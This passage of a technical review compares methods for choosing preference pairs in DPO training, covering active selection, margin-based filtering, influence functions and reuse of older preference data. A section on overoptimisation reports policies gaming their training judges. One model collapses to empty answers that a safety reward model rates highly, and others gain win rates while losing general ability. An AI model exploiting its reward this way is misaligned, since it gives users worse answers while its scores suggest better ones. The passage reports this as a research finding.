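### Limits of the sixfold saving

The label counts exclude the 26 million comparisons used to train the ensemble's frozen backbone, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. DRTS and DeltaUCB therefore used a backbone already trained to judge response quality before they collected their first label. Their early choices might be much worse in a specialist field where no good reward model exists. Melikidze and colleagues did not test a backbone without this training.

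The saving also depends on using DPO. The researchers repeated the experiment with two related methods: IPO, which aims for a fixed reward margin, and SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token. With SimPO, random selection gained 16.6 points and DRTS gained 18.1, a difference of about one standard deviation between training runs. With IPO, DRTS gained 15.8 points and random selection 12.3, while DeltaUCB gained only 12.6.

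Switching from DPO to SimPO thus helped random selection more than switching to DRTS did. But most of the extra gain came from AlpacaEval 2, so it may reflect more of an appeal to that benchmark's judge than broader ability.

### No consistent gain in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a test in which the policy generates all its own candidate responses. The researchers trained four models with between 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples at a time from datasets on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Their active rule closely resembles the one by Muldrew and colleagues. It first selects the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that they are least predictable, and then selects the pairs from those prompts whose implicit DPO rewards differ most.

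The judges ranged from DeBERTa, an older and weaker reward model, to a Skywork reward model and three sizes of GPT-5. In each experiment, the same judge supplied both the labels and the final win rates against the starting model.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model. Its advantage was most consistent with the GPT-5 judges. With the largest GPT-5 model as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons on general instructions after random selection and 49.0% after active selection. The differences were similar with the two smaller GPT-5 judges. Active selection did better in some combinations, including all three models trained on general instructions with the Skywork judge, but individual runs varied widely there.

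Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of selection and training compared with 9. The extra time would matter much less with human annotators than with an AI judge. If a GPU costs $5 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 24 cents, while a batch of 64 human labels costs $64 or more. Even a small reduction in human labels would pay for the computation, but these experiments showed no reliable reduction.

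### Higher win rates with lower ability

The researchers also tested every policy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In some runs, the win rate rose while the policy lost much of its general ability. On the harmlessness data with DeBERTa as the judge, random selection gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model a win rate of 97.9% and lowered its benchmark accuracy by 5.3 points.

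The clearest case involved Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, and Beaver, a reward model trained to judge safety. The researchers tracked 16 responses during training. At first the responses averaged 206 characters and none was empty. After 200 steps, ten were empty. After 500 steps, all of them were, and the win rate was above 70%. An empty response contains nothing harmful, which may be why Beaver scored it higher so often. Another model, trained against DeBERTa, made a remark about an election when asked what naphthalene does.

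These are severe forms of overoptimisation, and a win rate from the training judge cannot reveal them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* therefore uses benchmark accuracy as a second test that a policy must pass. Benchmarks are also incomplete, because a policy could keep its knowledge and still become less helpful.

Active selection seemed to prevent collapse in one model, Gemma. On the harmlessness data with random selection, Gemma's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points when Beaver was the judge and 12.4 points when DeBERTa was. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point in both cases. The researchers suggest that active selection may make fragile training runs more stable.

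The evidence for this is thin. Each average covers three runs, and the spread of the Beaver results is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two barely changing. One collapse in three runs against none could easily be chance. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the harmlessness data with DeBERTa as the judge, losing 11.5 points with random selection and 0.9 with active selection. With the same judge on general instructions, the pattern reversed, and it lost 9.4 points with active selection and none with random selection. Gemma lost more than nine points with both methods when Skywork judged general instructions. Across all 27 combinations, the average loss exceeded nine points six times with random selection and three times with active selection.

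### ActiveDPO selects by gradient

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, report a positive result under conditions that look similar. Their policies also generate their own responses and train with DPO. But their rule measures how much a pair could teach the policy, given the pairs already labelled:

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}\qquad\text{with}\qquad g=\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

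$r_\theta$ is the implicit DPO reward, and its gradient $\nabla r_\theta$ measures how the reward responds to a small change in each of the policy's parameters. The matrix $V$ sums the gradient differences of previously selected pairs. The uncertainty formula is the one Das and colleagues used in APO, with gradients in place of fixed features.

For example, suppose there are two parameters, $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and the rule has selected four pairs with $g=(1,0)$. $V$ then has 5 and 1 on its diagonal. Another pair with $g=(1,0)$ scores $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, while a pair with $g=(0,1)$ scores 1. The rule selects the pair with $g=(0,1)$ because the labels so far carry no information about the second parameter.

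Real models have far too many parameters for this calculation. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress them to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise a response's length would affect its chance of selection. The supporting theorem covers very wide, fully connected networks, and its extension to the transformers used in language models is incomplete.

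In each round, the latest policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and each method selected 50 pairs to label. The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions, with three models of 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. The baselines were random selection, APO, and the method of Muldrew and colleagues. Training on ActiveDPO's selections generally produced the responses with the highest average reward. The version of APO tested was at a disadvantage because it did not generate new responses as the policy improved.

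Muldrew and colleagues' method did well on Gemma. On Llama 2, it started well but deteriorated in later rounds and fell below random selection. Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with a large difference in estimated reward are useful early on, when the estimate is often wrong and a label can correct it, but that later the policy already ranks most of these pairs correctly. This is a plausible reason for the weak results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, which used nearly the same rule for longer.

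ActiveDPO's result has two weaknesses. The reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the final policies, and Lin and colleagues report no check of general ability. The reward model was a version of DeBERTa, the judge that gave win rates above 90% in the other study to policies that had lost much of their ability. Lin and colleagues used far fewer labels, so there was less opportunity for overoptimisation, but their rewards and win rates cannot rule it out. They also note that the differences between selection rules tend to be smaller on larger models.

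### Explaining the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The table adds two online experiments from the previous section and another study of DPO, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* In that study, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) chose pairs to label from a large pool before collecting any labels, using a criterion tied to the quality of the final policy.

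| Work | Source of the responses | What the rule selects | What trains on the labels | Compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues, large-gap rules | 30 models | A pair for every prompt | Policy | Much better |
| Melikidze and colleagues, bandit rules | 30 models | A pair for every prompt | Policy | Worse |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Current policy | Prompts, then pairs | Policy | No consistent gain |
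| Lin and colleagues | Latest policy | Prompts and pairs together | Policy | Better |
| Han and colleagues | Reference model | Pairs across all prompts | Policy | Better |
| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy | A pair for every prompt | Reward model and policy | Better |
| Singhal and colleagues | Current policy | Prompts, then pairs | Reward ensemble and policy | Better |

The most directly supported explanation is the source of the responses. Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS on smaller pools of models and trained a policy on each resulting dataset. The gain was 11.2 points with all 30 models, 9.0 with the five largest and five smallest, 7.3 with the 15 smallest, and 1.7 with the 15 largest. A large-gap rule evidently needs a pool with both poor and good responses.

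If quality follows a normal distribution, the best and worst of 30 responses are on average 3.6 times as far apart in quality as two random ones. The measured ratio for MaxMin was 3.5. The ratio stays the same however much the responses vary, but the gap itself shrinks with the variation, so a pool with a fifth of the variation has a fifth of the gap. A single policy probably produces responses of more uniform quality than 30 models of very different sizes do. Applying this to *Random Is Hard to Beat* is an inference, because that study did not report the quality gaps in its pairs or test a mixed pool.

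A varied pool of responses cannot be the whole explanation for active selection's advantage, because four of the studies in the table found that it beat random selection even when one policy wrote all the responses. Rules that pick unfamiliar pairs instead of pairs with large gaps may depend less on a varied pool, though no study has tested this directly.

How prompts are selected might also matter. Das and colleagues proved that random selection can miss a rare but important case, which favours choosing prompts actively. Entropy may be a poor criterion, because the formula in *Random Is Hard to Beat* adds up uncertainty over the whole response, so prompts that call for long answers would tend to score higher whether or not a label would be useful. The study did not test entropy and reward differences separately, so it does not show whether the choice of prompts hurt performance. ActiveDPO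 also selects prompts and did well, so selecting prompts is not harmful in itself.

The rule may also have relied on poor reward estimates. In DPO, a policy's implicit rewards all start at zero, so differences early in training are small and may be mostly noise. DRTS and DeltaUCB instead started with a well-trained reward model. This would explain why looking for large reward differences worked in one study and failed in the other, but this too is an inference.

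Partial evidence suggests that it matters whether the policy trains directly on the selected pairs. Compared with random selection, the InfoMax rule produced a slightly better reward model but a much worse DPO policy. A pair can help a reward model learn to score responses but still be a poor training example for a policy. Asghari and colleagues used a rule like InfoMax successfully, but their policy also trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model. That extra step may have supplied the large gaps between responses that InfoMax's own pairs lacked.

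However, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB hurt reward models too, so adding a reward model would not fix every bandit rule. The ranking of the rules also changes between experiments. In the nine-rule comparison, InfoMax produced better reward models than double Thompson sampling, the reverse of what Dwaracherla and colleagues found. Their reward model had to pick the best of 100 responses, which requires fine distinctions between good ones. RewardBench 2 covers a wider range of tasks, so a different kind of training pair may work better for it.

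Zhao and Jun left open whether a better reward model leads to a better policy, and it may not. Melikidze and colleagues tried a Skywork reward model as the annotator. It scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, against 74.4 for their usual judge, but the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse. To settle the disagreement, an experiment would need to run the same rules on both a mixed pool and a policy's own responses, and train policies both with DPO and through a reward model.

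## Experiments that train on part of a preference dataset

Discarding preference pairs that are already labeled saves compute but not annotation, and it can improve the policy if the discarded pairs were bad examples. Researchers have reported that training on 10% to 64% of a dataset can produce a better policy than training on all of it, but they disagree about which pairs to keep. Some keep the pairs with the smallest margins, some keep those with the largest, and some keep those in the middle.

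Shen, Sharma and Qin found that some preference datasets are highly redundant, so beating the full dataset is weak evidence for any of these rules. Comparing against a random subset of the same size is more informative.

### How strongly DPO learns from a pair

The dispute starts from the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is a pair's implicit margin, the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The gradient for the pair is therefore

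$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The pair's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and about 0.05 at a margin of 3. A pair that the policy cannot rank thus gets about ten times the weight of one it ranks confidently. This makes hard pairs look like the best use of limited compute.

The weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero, where the policy prefers the response that the annotator rejected, and reaches 0.95 at a margin of −3. If the policy has correctly learned a margin of 3 and someone swaps the label, the wrong label gets 20 times the weight that the right one had.

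Wrong labels are also more common among the hard pairs. Suppose 100 labels in 1,000 are wrong, and a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly whether or not their labels are wrong. It will disagree with 260 labels, and those pairs will have negative margins. The model is wrong on 180 of them and could learn from the labels, but the labels on the other 80 are wrong. So 31% of the pairs with negative margins have wrong labels, compared with fewer than 3% of the others.

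The gradient also depends on the bracketed difference. If two responses are almost identical, this difference is close to zero, and training on the pair changes the policy little even at full weight.

Every margin is 0 when DPO starts, so a selection rule has to use margins from a model that has already had some preference training. Researchers have chosen very different models for this.

### Keeping the smallest margins

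In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) ranked pairs by the margin $m$ and kept the lowest 10%. They computed the margins with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with DPO. They then used the selected pairs to train two other models, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The four datasets were SHP, which has 385,000 human preferences, and three synthetic sets of 61,000 to 100,000 preferences each.

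On AlpacaEval 2, the policies' length-adjusted win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%, and at least as high as with the full dataset. On RewardBench, the reward models scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with random selection, but lower than with the full dataset in three of four cases. On the Skywork dataset, for example, reasoning accuracy fell sharply, from 83.5% with the full dataset to 61.4%, slightly below the 63.4% from random selection.

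Qi and colleagues recommend keeping 10% to 15% of the data, but they base this on reward models trained on SHP alone. The models' accuracy rose from 62.8% with 5% of the data to 70.6% with 10%, then changed little, at 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of it.

Keeping a tenth of the pairs cut the total time on Skywork by only a third, from 126 minutes to 83, because two models have to score both responses in every pair before training can start. The rule also tends to select pairs with long responses. Picking the longest 10% of pairs achieved 28% of the rule's improvement over random selection.

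Qi and colleagues' gradient argument for the rule assumes that margins are not negative. But they rank pairs by signed margin, so the most negative come first. If the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score in more than 10% of pairs, the selected 10% contains only such pairs.

### Keeping the largest margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, argue for the opposite rule, which is to select pairs with large measured margins. They argue that noise in the rewards behind the labels can make a model underestimate the gap between two responses. Suppose one response is truly 2 points better, and noise either adds 2 to the gap or subtracts 2, with equal probability. The better response then wins 98% or 50% of the time, for an average of 74%, compared with 88% without noise. A model fitted to these labels infers a gap of about 1.05 instead of 2. Selecting pairs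 with large measured margins raises the estimate, because noise rarely reverses their labels and has often exaggerated their gaps.

They measured margins in two ways. The external margin is the difference between the two responses' scores from a separate reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. The implicit margin comes from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset. They then trained a policy of the same size on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule, using Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.

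| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest external margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| External margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
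| Both margins combined (BeeS) | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six tests, and pairs with negative margins did much worse. Pairs with the largest implicit margins also did worse on the Reddit summaries, with a win rate 16 points below that of random pairs. On two of the three datasets, training on the full dataset gave worse results than training on 2,000 random pairs.

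BeeS, short for Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection, combines the two margins. It first converts each margin $m_i$ to a number between 0 and 1, and then merges the results as if they were independent probabilities that the label is right:

$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i,L,U)-L}{U-L}\qquad P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

Clipping raises any margin below $L$ to $L$ and lowers any above $U$ to $U$. Deng and colleagues set $L$ to −2 and $U$ near the top of the observed range. If $U$ is 8, a pair with two margins of 6 gets 0.8 for each and a combined score of 0.94. A pair with margins of 6 and −1 gets 0.8 and 0.1, which combine to 0.31. The scores are useful for ranking pairs but are not real probabilities, since a margin of 0 becomes 0.2 and counts as evidence against the label.

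BeeS selected 6,000 preference pairs, about 10% of the data, from either UltraFeedback or a variant of it. Llama policies with 8 billion parameters trained on these pairs had length-adjusted win rates 4.9 to 10.1 points higher than those trained on randomly selected pairs, and 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than those trained on the full dataset. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the advantage over the full dataset was only 0.2 points.

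BeeS also helped when the policy generated new pairs in each of three rounds. Keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs per round raised the final length-adjusted win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%, though this test had no random subset for comparison.

Training on pairs with large margins is risky when the KL penalty is weak. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 and trained on 6,000 pairs with the largest external or implicit margins, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than ten points.

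### Response quality and variability

A margin doesn't show whether either response is any good. Two excellent answers can have the same margin as two useless ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, therefore score all $n$ responses to a prompt and compute two numbers:

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_i s_i\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-\mu)^2$$

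The mean $\mu$ measures quality and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures variability. The filter discards the third of prompts with the highest variability and keeps the higher-quality half of the rest, which leaves 33% of the data. In the main experiments, a response's score is its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o.

They tested the rule on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Over three training runs, the selected third gave an average AlpacaEval win rate of 16.8%, compared with 13.2% for a random third and 18.0% for the full dataset. On two other benchmarks, any gain over random selection was within the variation between runs. The accompanying text calls these SimPO runs, but the numbers match the DPO results. The separate SimPO result shows a larger gain, with 25.2% for the selected third against 4.9% for random selection and 17.5%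 for the full dataset, but it comes from a single run.

Most of the benefit with DPO seems to come from the quality filter. Selecting for low variability alone gave 13.7%, about the same as random selection, and adding the quality filter raised this to 17.7%. On Preference-Dissection, a dataset of human-labeled response pairs, models trained on the different subsets all scored within a point of each other on AlpacaEval.

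The scores can also help identify bad labels. One UltraFeedback prompt asks who sings "Jim Dandy to the Rescue" in the film *Overboard*. Only one of the four responses gives the reference answer, LaVern Baker. GPT-4, which labeled the dataset, rated that response 2.75 and rated one that names Cher 3.25. A policy that favors the correct answer would have a negative margin on this pair, so a rule that keeps pairs with small margins would select it.

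Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, recommend high variability instead. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model predicts the probability $p_{ij}$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from a coin toss:

$$\mathrm{PVar}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(p_{ij}-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

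The variance ranges from 0 to 0.25. Five responses with rewards 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give a variance of 0.09, and five with rewards 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 0.14. The largest gap between rewards is 4 in both cases, but the second set has six pairs with unequal rewards instead of four.

Guo and colleagues proved that a low variance limits the size of the DPO gradient. But the version of the theorem that covers an external reward model adds an error term at least twice the largest difference between that model's rewards and the policy's implicit ones. A difference of 0.125 on one response is enough to make this term as large as the maximum possible variance, so the case for the rule depends on the experiments.

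One study kept the half of the prompts with the highest variance and trained on the best and worst of the policy's own responses. Across two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two datasets, length-adjusted win rates were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than with a random half. In six further tests, selecting by variance beat selecting by the largest reward gap by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In the most quoted result, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a win rate of 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. That experiment had no random 10% for comparison, and the labels described in the paper as human came from GPT-4.

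Neither variability nor preference variance depends on the labels, so a developer could apply either rule before paying annotators. Lee and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4o reference answer costs about half a cent, compared with 67 cents for a human label. However, their experiments used existing labels.

### Influence functions

All these rules guess which pairs are useful from some property of the responses. An influence function estimates it more directly, by predicting how the loss on a separate validation set would change if the developer left one pair out of training. The simplest version is the dot product of two gradients:

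$$\mathrm{IF}(d)=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}\cdot\nabla\ell(d)$$

The first gradient is the average over the validation set, and the second is computed on the training pair $d$. If a model has two parameters and its validation gradient is (1, 0.5), a pair with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 2, so training on it should reduce the validation loss. A pair with gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −0.5, so training on it should increase the loss.

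Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that pairs with medium influence were the best to train on. They calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, then continued training on the lowest, middle or highest third. Only the middle third reduced the loss on test pairs steadily. The lowest third raised it, and with the highest third it fell and then rose again, as a few pairs gained very large margins while the margins of many others shrank. Their truncated influence function therefore keeps only pairs whose influence is between a lower and an upper threshold. They suggest that validation labels are noisy, so a pair that matches them extremely well may be matching their errors.

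Computing these gradients took ten hours for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with two quantities that need no gradients and took five minutes to compute. LossDiff is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. IRM is the implicit reward margin $m$. LossDiff-IRM combines the two by keeping pairs for which both values fall in the middle range.

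They tested it with DPO and a related method, SLiC, on five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, keeping 52% to 64% of about 49,000 pairs. With DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, training on the kept pairs gave an average win rate of 86.6% over the starting model on four tests, compared with 77.8% for the full dataset and 75.0% for a random subset of the same size. On Qwen3 8B, the corresponding win rates were 68.7%, 61.8% and 61.7%. The headline improvement of 13.58% over full-data training is a relative increase, not a difference in percentage points.

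The rule also uses 12,227 labelled validation pairs that the policy never trains on, but adding those pairs to the training data did not produce similar gains. The validation labels do not need to be very clean. With 40% of them reversed, Llama's win rate on UltraFeedback prompts was 79.0%, still above the 77.6% from training on the full dataset.

Most of Llama's gain came from LossDiff. On the same prompts, dropping the highest and lowest 10% by margin alone gave 76.9%, slightly less than training on the full dataset, while dropping the highest and lowest 10% by LossDiff gave 82.4%.

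### Why the advice on margins conflicts

The table compares each rule with a random subset of the same size and with the full dataset. The first four rows use AlpacaEval win rates and the last uses average win rates over the starting model, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows.

| Rule | Part kept | Policies trained | Gain over random, in points | Gain over full dataset, in points |
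|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest implicit margins (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | Llama 8B | 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Largest combined margins (Deng and colleagues) | 10% | Llama 8B | 4.9 to 10.1 | 1.4 to 4.1 |
| High quality, low variability (Lee and colleagues) | 33% | Llama 8B, three runs | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| High preference variance (Guo and colleagues) | 50% | Llama 8B, Mistral 7B | 0.2 to 3.4 | Not reported |
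| Middle LossDiff and margin (Zhang and colleagues) | 64% | Llama 8B, Qwen 8B | 7.0 to 11.5 | 6.9 to 8.8 |

Much of the conflict probably comes from different definitions of a margin. Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between external and implicit margins, and many pairs with a large implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. A rule that selects pairs with large margins can therefore choose quite different pairs depending on which margin it uses.

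The meaning of a large implicit margin also depends on how the scoring model was trained. Zhang and colleagues compute margins after the policy has trained once on the whole dataset, so a large margin may be a reason to drop a pair, because the policy may have already learned it. BeeS uses a scoring model trained on only 2,000 pairs, so for most pairs a large margin predicts that the label is right, which is a reason to keep the pair.

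The results for negative margins on UltraFeedback are the hardest to reconcile. Training on pairs with negative margins ruined the policy in Deng and colleagues' study, but training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins beat random selection in Qi and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that Deng and colleagues trained their scoring model on UltraFeedback's own labels, so a strongly negative margin marks a label that contradicts the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues used a model trained on other data, and its negative margins may partly reflect preferences that differ from UltraFeedback's. Deng and colleagues also used a more extreme 3% of the data. No experiment has separated these explanations.

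Label noise matters because a large positive margin means that the label agrees with the scores, whereas a prompt's responses can vary widely in score whether or not the label agrees. This could be only part of the reason that high variability hurt Lee and colleagues' DPO policies while large positive margins helped in BeeS. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's own ratings as scores, labels and scores agreed by construction, yet high variability still did no better than random selection with SimPO. They also never tested high variability together with high quality, so their high-variability subset may have done badly because it contained poor responses. Guo and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having the policy write its own responses and using the same reward model to measure variance and label the pairs.

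Differences between models are the explanation with the least support. Zhang and colleagues found that their rule selects different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a family such as Pythia than between families, and they conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. They also found that filtering by GPT-4's ratings raised Llama's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen's from 62.1% to 52.2%. That benchmark has only 80 questions, so a change of ten points could be chance. Neither result shows what happens when the same pair is added to two models' training data.

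Qi and colleagues found that the choice of scoring model made little difference. Subsets selected by models from three different series gave Gemma reward models almost the same accuracy, between 74.9% and 75.9%. A more direct test of whether a pair's usefulness depends on the model being trained would train two models, each on its own subset and on the other's. If usefulness does depend on the model, each should do better with its own subset.

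## Reusing preference data collected from another model

A developer that replaces its model still owns the comparisons it bought for the old one. But those comparisons are between the old model's responses, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a pair of responses that helps one model may harm another. A developer can reuse the old data in four ways.

| Kind of reuse | New responses | New labels | Main risk |
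|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs train the new policy | None | None | The policy learns about responses it would never write |
| An old reward model trains the new policy | All | None | The scores are wrong for the new responses |
| Old prompts, answered and labelled afresh | All | All | The prompts no longer expose the model's weaknesses |
| Old pairs plus a smaller set of new ones | Some | Some | The old pairs swamp the new ones |

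Keeping only the prompts saves the work of collecting realistic requests, but all the labels have to be new. An AI judge can supply them cheaply.

### How old labels miss new mistakes

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The old model wrote A 60% of the time, B 38% and C 2%. The new model writes A 6% of the time, B 38% and C 56%. The coverage ratio is the largest value, across the responses, of the new probability divided by the old one. Here it is 56 / 2 = 28, for response C.

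A pair contains two responses, so its importance weight is the product of two such ratios:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

| Pair | Number in 1,000 old pairs | Number in 1,000 pairs from the new model | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 456 | 46 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 24 | 67 | 2.8 |
| B and C | 15 | 426 | 28 |

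The remaining pairs contain the same response twice. Training the new model depends mainly on whether B or C is better, and only 15 old labels compare the two directly. If people prefer C 60% of the time, a majority of 15 labels will favour B about one time in five. With 426 labels this would almost never happen. Weighting makes the 15 pairs count as much as 426 in the loss, but they still contain only 15 judgements.

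A reward model that could represent people's preferences exactly would get B and C right given enough old labels, even without weights. Real reward models can only approximate those preferences, and they fit the most common pairs best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proved that this problem can persist with unlimited data. An unweighted reward model converges to the best fit for the old policy's responses, which is generally not the best fit for the new policy's.

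DPO fails in another way, because most of the old pairs train the new model to shift probability between A and B. Even if A is terrible, eliminating it fixes only the 6% of cases in which the new model would have written A. When responses are hundreds of words long, the new model may have almost no chance of writing either response in an old pair. Training on that pair then helps only if it also improves the responses the model does write.

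### How fast preference data ages

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and Meta trained each new reward model on all the batches of these comparisons collected so far. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on stored conversations.

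| Latest batch in training | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model scored 15 points lower on a batch collected less than a month later. When annotators judged responses while chatting with the model themselves, the reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

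These figures may overstate the ageing. If the policy's gradual changes were the cause, accuracy should keep falling with time, but the September model did as well on the December batch as on the October one. Memorisation could also cause an immediate drop, if the score on a model's own batch included pairs it had trained on. In another experiment by Nie and colleagues, newly trained reward models agreed with only about 60% of held-out labels from single annotators, so 72.5% looks suspiciously high.

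### Training on old pairs alone

Amazon faced this problem with machine translation. Its translators had corrected the output of older systems, producing preference pairs of corrected and original translations. The company then moved to GPT-OSS 120B, a much stronger model. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) calls preference data stale if, for many examples, the old preferred response is better than the new model's own response in a few respects and worse in the rest. The old corrections followed Amazon's style guide better than the new model's translations did, for example by using conversational Hindi instead of formal vocabulary, but they were usually worse overall.

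Editors tend to change as little as they can. Of about 24,000 corrected Hindi translations, 55% were closer to the old system's output and 24% were closer to the new model's. A model trained to imitate the corrections therefore also learns to imitate the old system.

StalePO, the method that Dhaipule and colleagues propose, tries to learn from the corrections without copying them. The main part of its loss is

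$$\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected translations, with an adjustment for changes at each token. Both rewards start near zero, where the loss pushes only $r_l$ down. By the time $r_l$ has reached −2, the loss pushes $r_w$ down too. Both old translations become less probable, the rejected one more so. A second term penalises the policy if the new model's own original translation becomes less probable.

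The main measure was the share of translated segments that passed all seven of an AI judge's quality checks. On Hindi, StalePO raised this share by 14.9 points and imitating the corrections raised it by 1.8, while DPO lowered it by 0.4. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a similar gain for StalePO, of 13.8 points. The downward push alone raised the share by 0.6 points, and adding the penalty that protects the model's own translation increased the gain to 7.4. On Turkish, where the researchers did not filter the corrections for style, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2.

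Despite this gain, the share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points according to the AI judge and 3.5 according to the translators, mostly because the model left some phrases untranslated. Each method's Hindi score comes from a single training run. Dhaipule and colleagues did not collect new corrections of GPT-OSS's output, so the experiment shows that old labels can be useful but not how many new ones they replace.

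Old corrections are also risky as a test set. Imitating them raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by 8.4 points, but few additional segments passed every check. StalePO had the lowest BLEU score of all the methods, so a developer using the old corrections as references would have picked the wrong model.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a similarly weak result for DPO on another model's pairs. EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from pairs generated by the smaller aya-3B, and often gained nothing or got slightly worse. When each model was trained on its own pairs, DPO came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings for EuroLLM-9B and 11 of 14 for aya-3B. The aya-3B pairs evidently helped aya-3B itself, so bad data alone doesn't explain the weak result. EuroLLM-9B may have gained little because the pairs came from a model a third its size.

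### Training with an old reward model

A developer with old preference pairs can also train a reward model on them and use it to score the new policy's responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that generating fresh responses this way generally beat learning from the stored responses alone. The advantage was largest when the starting model seldom wrote the best responses. Both approaches used the same labels, so the benefit came from using them to score the policy's own responses.

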